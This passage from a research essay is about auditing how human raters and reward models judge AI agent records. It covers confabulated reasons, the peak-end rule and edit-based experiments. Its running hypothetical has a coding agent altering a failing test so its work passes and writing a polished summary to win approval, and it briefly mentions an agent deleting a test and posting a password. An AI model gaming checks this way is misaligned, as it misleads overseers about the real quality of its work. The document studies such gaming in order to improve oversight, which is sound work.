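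The experiment shows that people can write a normal-looking justification by describing whatever is on the screen, but 91% isn't an error rate for labels or marks, because nobody swaps choices in ordinary data collection. Justifications of undetected swaps had about the same length and timing as real ones, so an auditor can't use fluency to pick out the true reasons. To measure how readily a particular group of raters justifies choices they didn't make, an auditor could deliberately swap a few choices and properly explain the swaps afterward.

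Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. Wu calmly told 15 of them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine corrected the error nearly every time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of these corrections depended on having written reasons to check. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time when the conversation contained its choice but not its reasoning, compared with 1.5% when the reasoning was included.

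### Long episodes and the peak-end rule

Long episodes add another difficulty because the rater has to combine many moments. Under the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and mostly ignore its length. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, people did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

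Suppose four steps of an agent's work irritate a user at levels 6, 8, 7 and 2, and the user judges the session exactly by this rule. The overall irritation is (8 + 2)/2 = 5. The table shows the overall irritation if one of the four steps is replaced with a step that causes none.

| Step replaced | Its irritation | Overall irritation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
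| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The mildest step has the largest effect because it came last. A user who remembered perfectly how irritating each step was would still mark the wrong steps, probably step 2 first and then step 3. A reward model could learn this pattern from enough labels, since the record includes the order of the steps.

The rule describes how people remember their own experiences, so it may fit someone who has just spent an hour with a coding agent better than an overseer who reads a finished record and can scroll back. It's also only a rough summary of how people judge. But if anything like it holds for overseers, the end of a record deserves extra attention in an audit, because few raters would give "it came last" as a reason.

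### What people can report while they work

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the most detailed reply to Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, because that information is in short-term memory. Reports go wrong when people have to infer an answer because they never attended to the information or have since forgotten it. In many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the question came too late, or people could answer it without consulting their memory.

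The evidence includes experiments in which people sorted cards and stated the rule they were following. In one, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave fit their placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These figures are remarkable, but a sorting rule is much easier to put into words than a feeling that an agent was careless.

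The two sides also disagree about a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords. Maier would casually set one cord swinging, and people typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, and they all credited that rather than the swinging cord. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step did mention the hint. The people who left it out remembered the solution as arriving all at once. Overseers might similarly be able to report what influenced them when they reasoned their way to a verdict, but not when the verdict was a quick impression.

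This account creates a problem for asking raters which steps would have changed their choice if the agent had done something ordinary instead, the question that seemed closest to the definition of importance. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can't answer hypothetical questions from memory, because the imagined situation never happened. Raters have to predict their own behavior, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants were poor at that.

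An auditor could instead have raters think aloud as they read, which would show whether they noticed the altered test and what they thought of it at the time. The auditor should ask them to say whatever is on their mind, because asking them to report suspicious steps would make them look for some. Thinking aloud would still miss some influences. People tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, and well-practiced reactions leave little to report, so an experienced reviewer might say the least about their fastest judgments. Asking raters afterward isn't a good substitute, because a later comparison of methods found substantial forgetting or fabrication in after-the-fact reports on every task tested.

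Nisbett and Wilson accept much of this. They grant that people know what they are attending to and how they feel about it. They doubt only that people can observe how one led to the other. So both sides would trust a rater's report of seeing the agent change a test more than a rater's report that the change lowered their rating.

### Raters' habits and consistency

Raters agree poorly about which passages to highlight, perhaps because they mark carelessly or because each person explains in their own way. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second possibility. Its four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on the labels (κ between 0.31 and 0.41).

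The researchers turned each label and its explanation into a vector $e$, and the two sentences into a vector $x$, both of length 1. They then removed the part of $e$ that merely reflected the sentences:

$$e' = e - (e^\top x)\,x$$

A classifier given one of these vectors, rescaled to length 1, correctly identified which of the four annotators had written the explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Explanations therefore contain some information about who wrote them, although a single explanation contains little.

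Stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful, though. As Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict, someone with fixed ideas about what should matter will explain their judgments consistently whether or not those ideas shaped the judgments. Part of the signal is also writing style, since features such as length and the use of words like "might" identified the annotator 50% of the time. An auditor can still use a rater's habits as a baseline. If a rater marks the test run in nearly every record, the auditor learns little about a particular judgment from one more such mark, and more from a mark the rater seldom makes.

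Another check compares a rater's reasons with their answers. Tamber and colleagues built this check into the interface they used to collect judgments about agents' privacy leaks. It warned raters if they preferred a response after marking it as the only one that leaked information, or called two responses tied after labeling them differently. A language model then audited every written explanation. It identified which response the explanation favored, looked for conflicts with the boxes the rater had ticked, and checked that the content the rater mentioned was present.

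These are sensible ways to catch careless work, but a rater can pass all of them and still name the wrong cause. In the coding case, the agent did run the tests, and praising it for that is consistent with approving of its work, whether or not the tests led to the approval. Checking whether a label is reasonable has the same limit. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) count a label as reasonable if someone who disagrees with it could still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. This keeps minority opinions from being thrown out as errors, but it doesn't show whether the rater used that reasoning. Warnings about contradictions may even make reasons look more faithful than they are, if raters respond by changing their answers to match.

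### Marks as statements of what should count

A mark that is wrong about what caused a judgment can still be useful to a developer as a statement of what agents should do. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that such statements contain information that preferences lack. They showed language model judges the raters' labels and explanations for one response, then had the judges assess another response to the same task. On 30 tasks that the researchers had carefully labeled themselves, the judges' average agreement with the researchers' labels rose from κ = 0.45 to 0.54 on leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 on omissions.

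They also trained three small language models with each of two rewards. One reward came from a model that had learned to predict preferences and labels for leaks. The other came from a judge that read the raters' full annotations for the task, including their explanations. The table shows how often the trained models' responses included everything relevant without leaking private information.

| Model | Before training | Learned reward model | Judge that reads annotations |
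|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The explanations may account for only part of the difference. The judge also had the omission labels, which the learned reward model lacked, and it had annotations for the same task it was scoring. The models that graded the final responses read annotations too, which may have favored this method. Still, the explanations were useful here without anyone having to establish that they were causally accurate.

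### Stated importance and importance in behavior

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) directly measures the gap between stated and actual priorities, but in language models rather than people. The researchers had 13 models summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. Very short summaries force a model to leave things out, so what it keeps in the shortest ones is presumably what it treats as most important. They also asked models to rate the importance of the same kinds of information from 1 to 5.

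The summaries revealed very stable priorities, with an average correlation of 0.98 between repeated runs. The ratings were less stable, at 0.45, and their correlation with the summaries averaged only 0.33. Unstable ratings explain only part of this weak agreement. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with one another at 0.73, which would allow a correlation of about 0.85 with its summaries, but the actual correlation was 0.56, the highest of any model.

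Eighteen human experts rated importance too, but they didn't write summaries, so the study can't show whether their ratings matched their own behavior. The paper warns that people may not write summaries in line with their ratings. In one example, three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied an importance of 2.5. This shows that the physicians disagreed with the models, but it doesn't show that they misjudged what mattered to them. The experts also disagreed with one another, with average correlations from 0.16 for astrophysics papers to 0.60 for meetings.

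The same design would work for overseers, who could rate how much different kinds of events matter and then judge agents whose records differ in those events. For now, the study is better evidence about AI judges. Given its results, a developer shouldn't assume that a language model's list of important events describes how it scores a record.

### Missed events, misreported effects and different standards

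A developer may be dissatisfied with a rater's marks for three reasons, which need different remedies. The rater may not have noticed an event. They may have noticed it but be wrong about its effect on them. Or they may report its effect correctly but judge by a standard that the developer rejects. The table gives an example of each from the coding case, adding a second rater who likes it when agents get rid of failing tests. The examples assume that the reward model has learned what the rater responds to and that its attributions are faithful.

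| Problem | Example | Rater's mark | Attribution | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event | Nobody reads the code that fixes the bug | None | Near zero | Show raters the code changes |
| Misreported effect | The summary wins approval, but the rater doesn't realize it | None | In the agent's favor | Hide the summary until raters have judged the work |
| Different standard | The second rater approves of altering the test | In the agent's favor | In the agent's favor | Change the instructions, or discuss the standard |

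Attributions are most useful for finding effects that raters misreport. If the reward model favors polished summaries but hardly any rater marks one as having moved them, the auditor has found a possible effect that just asking raters would have missed. But the model may be using the summary to predict approval that something else caused, or it may have picked up a preference that no rater had. Wu trained reward models on labels with half the choices flipped at random, which leaves nothing about the raters' preferences to learn. The scores still correlated with response length at 0.39. Someone who computed attributions for those models might well have concluded that raters like long answers.

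When raters miss an event such as the bug fix, the attribution shows at most that the event doesn't affect the score. It would show the same if they had seen the fix and not cared. An auditor can separate these cases by asking raters a factual question, such as whether the agent changed the code that caused the error, before asking for their reasons. Another way is to use Tamber and colleagues' procedure, which shows raters an AI-generated comparison of the responses and lets them revise their answers. A rater who changes their answer probably missed something the first time, though the comparison could also have swayed them.

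When a rater's standard differs from the developer's, the mark already shows it, with less work than a reward model would take. Training raters to report their reasons more accurately wouldn't help, since their reports are already correct. The attribution adds something mainly if raters hide their standard because they know the developer would object. Neither the mark nor the attribution shows whose standard is better, and if people who use the agent every day keep approving of something the developer forbids, perhaps the developer should reconsider.

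## Editing a trajectory and asking for the judgment again

A rater's mark and a reward model's attribution both imply a prediction about how the judgment would change if an event had been different. An edit test checks this prediction by replacing the event with something neutral, as in the definition of importance, and getting new judgments from the reward model and from people.

The new judgments have to come from fresh raters, so an edit test measures how a group of raters responds to an event, not how one rater did.

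### Edits to what a reward model scores

Changing only one thing in a text is hard. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and told it to change nothing else. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, so anyone comparing an original with its rewrite would wrongly count some of the benefit of better spelling as an effect of the attribute.

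Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The first rewrite changes the attribute, the second changes it back, and the comparison is between the two rewrites. If $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of response $y$ with the attribute present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$), the effect for a response that originally has the attribute is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

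Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so its effect cancels.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o changed it back. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

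The method is provably unbiased if rewriting errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Edits to agents' records could easily break the first condition, because adding tampering to a clean record may create contradictions with later steps that removing it from another record doesn't.

RATE also measured the well-known bias toward long responses. Simply comparing long responses with short ones suggested that this bias was strong in several leading reward models, but the double-rewrite estimates were much smaller. Much of the apparent bias may come from other differences between long and short responses.

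RATE averages over many texts. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains individual comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4o make the preferred response worse, or the rejected one better, on each of 15 attributes, then checked which edits reversed the reward model's preference. On two datasets of short responses, they found edits to each of the two responses that reversed the preference in 69% and 80% of comparisons, but on a dataset of long responses they found them in only 33%. With two simpler ways of generating edits, the figure was at most 26% on any dataset.

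An auditor of long agent records should measure changes in score or approval rate, because a single edit will often matter without reversing the verdict.

Some edits exposed odd behavior. One reward model preferred a response that declined to help with betting on dog fights, and its score for that response rose when the edit added disrespect toward the user or incorrect information. But Jiang and colleagues rewrote each response only once, so the rewriting itself may partly explain such changes.

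*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) describes a method for agents in a simulator. The method returns to a state in the original run, chooses different actions from there, and compares the average rewards of the two stretches. Everything in the alternative stretch could really happen, but the later steps change too, so the comparison doesn't isolate one event. The method also favors pairs with large differences in reward. This is sensible for teaching someone what a reward function rewards, but an auditor who picked edits this way would overestimate how much events usually matter.

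Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of people to test whether 800 such pairs could teach it to predict the rewards of new stretches. Its predictions correlated with the true values at no more than 0.60. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used when an agent has already emailed a customer.

### Events a task needs and events that move a judgment

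Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, edit trajectories to find steps the agent didn't need. They take a successful run, remove one step along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and replay the rest. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant. If it fails, they label the step necessary, though they acknowledge that failure doesn't prove this. In their example, an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom and back, and takes some clothes from the cabinet. The detour was unnecessary, but removing only the walk back leaves the agent in the bathroom, so the task fails.

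Replay also can't test steps that only gather information, because the later actions are already fixed and removing such a step changes nothing. Wen and colleagues label all such steps necessary by default.

The table applies their method to the invented coding case. Suppose that success means passing the original test and that the bug fix is enough to pass it.

| Event | Result of removal and replay | Importance to the rater |
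|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the code | Necessary by default | 0 |
| 2. Alters a failing test | Redundant | +0.50 |
| 3. Fixes a real bug | Necessary | 0 |
| 4. Runs the tests | Necessary by default | 0 |
| 5. Writes a clear summary | Redundant | −0.10 |

The only two events that changed the rater's judgment are the two that the task didn't need. Removal and replay is a good way to make agents more efficient, but its labels can't serve as the correct answers in an audit of overseers. Those answers have to come from people judging the edited records.

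### Edits that people have judged

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) did this with restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and left the rest alone. Five crowdworkers then rated each version from one to five stars. The researchers also trained a language model to predict the ratings and measured how its predictions changed. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect went from negative to positive.

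| Aspect | People's ratings | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The model put the four aspects in the right order but overstated the effect of service by about 45%. This is encouraging for learning about people from a model of their judgments, but the task was easy. The reviews were short, and the crowdworkers rated how positive a review was, not whether they approved of anything.

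Explanations of the model did less well. Abraham and colleagues compared several explanation methods with a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired mix of good and bad aspects and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Most of the methods did no better than this baseline.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) come closer to the auditor's problem. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of AI responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and reward models scored the same pairs. The models disagreed with the majority of raters 39.4% of the time on average. The rate was about 15% for list formatting and over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

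Bharadwaj and colleagues showed raters both versions side by side, which probably drew attention to the edited feature. They suggest this is one reason why people's responses to some features differed from those in the reward models' training data. The raters also weren't the people whose choices had trained the models, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two groups.

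Other researchers have shown people different versions of an agent's record. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants rate their trust in an assistant after reading four simulated week-long logs. The assistant sometimes acts without permission or keeps asking after the user has delegated a task, but the outcomes are always correct, so differences in trust should reflect its conduct. Because the same participants read all four logs, one log could affect how they judge the next. To avoid this problem, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) shows separate groups an academic advising session with or without errors.

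Nobody seems to have edited agents' records and then compared the effects on raters with both event marks and attributions.

### An experiment to compare marks with attributions

The experiment needs a reward model trained on one group of raters, new trajectories for it to score, and more raters from the same group. It could run as follows:

1. List about ten candidate events in each trajectory before anyone sees marks or attributions. If the candidates came from the marks, the experiment couldn't detect influences that raters miss, and taking them from the attributions would create the opposite problem.
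2. Have some raters judge the original and then say whether each listed event counted for the agent, against it or neither. Compute signed attributions for the same events.
3. Write a neutral replacement for each event. Also write a null edit, which rewords part of the record without changing what happened.
4. Randomly assign other raters to the original or one edited version. They give only a judgment. Score every version with the reward model too.
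5. Compare the marks and the attributions by how well they rank the measured effects on raters.

The null edit measures how much judgments change when only the record's wording changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests automatic graders of AI scientists' work. On one benchmark, null edits changed the score by 0.02, the same as repeating the run, while flipping the evidence changed it by 0.67. On another, the figures were 0.08 and 0.21, so null edits changed the score more than a third as much as flipping the evidence did.

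Both sources should also have to beat three simple baselines. The first gives every event equal weight, and the second gives all the weight to the last event. The third uses a language model's guesses about what influenced the raters, made without seeing any marks, attributions or judgments. These guesses serve the same purpose as those of the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study.

For the score, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, offer a useful measure called order-faithfulness. It checks whether an explanation puts pairs of changes in the same order as their measured effects. In their tests on language models, the best method averaged 0.74 out of 1. A version for events could weight each pair by how much the two effects differ:

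$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |I_i - I_j|\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |I_i - I_j|}$$

Here $I_i$ is the measured importance of event $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the source orders the pair correctly, 0 if it reverses the order and ½ if it ties them. In the coding case, suppose the rater says that the altered test counted against the agent and the test run counted in its favor. The attribution indicates only that the summary counted in the agent's favor. Seven pairs of events have different true effects.

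| Source | Pairs in the right order | Weighted score $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's marks | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Reward model's attribution | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| All weight on the last event, in the agent's favor | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The attribution does better than the marks if every pair counts equally, but worse if large differences count more. Because the choice of score can decide the result, the researchers should choose the score in advance. The attribution also does no better than a baseline that always chooses the last event, which nobody would notice without including that baseline.

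When the attributions rank changes in people's approval badly, the reward model's own scores for the edited versions help explain why. If the attributions rank changes in the model's score well, the model depends on different events from the raters. If they rank those changes badly too, the attribution method is inaccurate, whether or not the model depends on the same events as the raters.

### How many judgments it takes

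Suppose an edit raises approval from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

judgments. For a change from 50% to 70%, this gives $7.84 \times 0.46 / 0.04 \approx 90$. Ten edited versions and one shared original therefore need about 990 judgments. Testing ten events also creates ten chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction tests each at the 0.5% level, which raises the requirement to about 150 per version and 1,700 in all.

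Smaller effects take far more judgments to detect. In the coding case, replacing the altered test raises approval from 30% to 80%, and detecting this would take about 12 judgments per version. Replacing the summary lowers approval from 30% to 20%, which would take about 290 judgments per version to detect.

Every edited version is compared with the same original, so it helps to collect extra judgments of the original. Collecting 180 judgments of the original and 57 of each edit reduces the total from 990 to 750, with the same power before correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid raters about $15 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 judgments cost $2,500 if each takes ten minutes.

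That is practical for one trajectory but not for hundreds. Pooling the judgments by type of event makes a larger study feasible. Suppose 30 trajectories each contain the same ten types of event, such as altering a test or writing a polished summary. Judging each original and each edited version three times gives 90 judgments per type of edit and 90 for the originals, or 990 in total. Getting the same precision for each trajectory separately would take 29,700.

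Pooling gives an average effect for each type, so a type that pleases raters in some trajectories and annoys them in others could appear not to matter. The ranking also covers only ten types, too few to separate two sources of similar quality. But pooled results are more likely to hold for new trajectories than results from a single record. Researchers could start with the pooled study and then collect more judgments on types where marks and attributions disagree.

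### Where the edit test can fail

Some edits make a record incoherent. If someone removes the altered test but leaves a later message that mentions it, raters may react to the contradiction. The editor can repair the message, but then two events have changed. People outside the main experiment should check each version for contradictions and confirm that the intended event changed. Abraham and colleagues checked whether their edits made the intended change, and the majority label matched the goal for 99% of them.

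A natural-sounding edit can still be wrong because, as Toker and colleagues point out, changing one fact would often change others, which a person editing the text may leave alone. They generated texts from explicit rules about how facts depend on one another, so they could carry each change through to the facts that depend on it. Explanations based on a language model's own edits, which had done well against human-written edits in CEBaB, averaged only 0.49 for order-faithfulness on these texts. Holding the other events fixed is right for an overseer reading a finished record, but the result doesn't show how the overseer would judge an agent that had actually behaved differently from that point on.

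Editing one event at a time can also miss events that matter only in combination. In the record where an agent deletes a test and posts a password, editing out either violation leaves the judgment unchanged because the other remains, so a rater who marked both would get no credit. Ten events form 45 pairs, and testing each pair with 90 judgments would take 4,050 more judgments.

Randomly choosing which of the ten events to replace for each rater requires fewer judgments. With 180 judgments, about 90 raters see each event and 90 see its replacement, so the same judgments can be used to estimate the effects of all ten events. They can also reveal strong interactions between events, though reliable estimates need more data. However, a typical version has about half its events replaced, so the measured effects may not apply to the original record.

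Finally, no rater should see two versions of the same trajectory. Raters can still judge several different trajectories, and if each judged ten, the pooled study would need about 100 people. But someone who has seen several agents tamper with tests may start to look for tampering. The researchers should randomize the order and check whether the effects in raters' first judgments match those in later ones.
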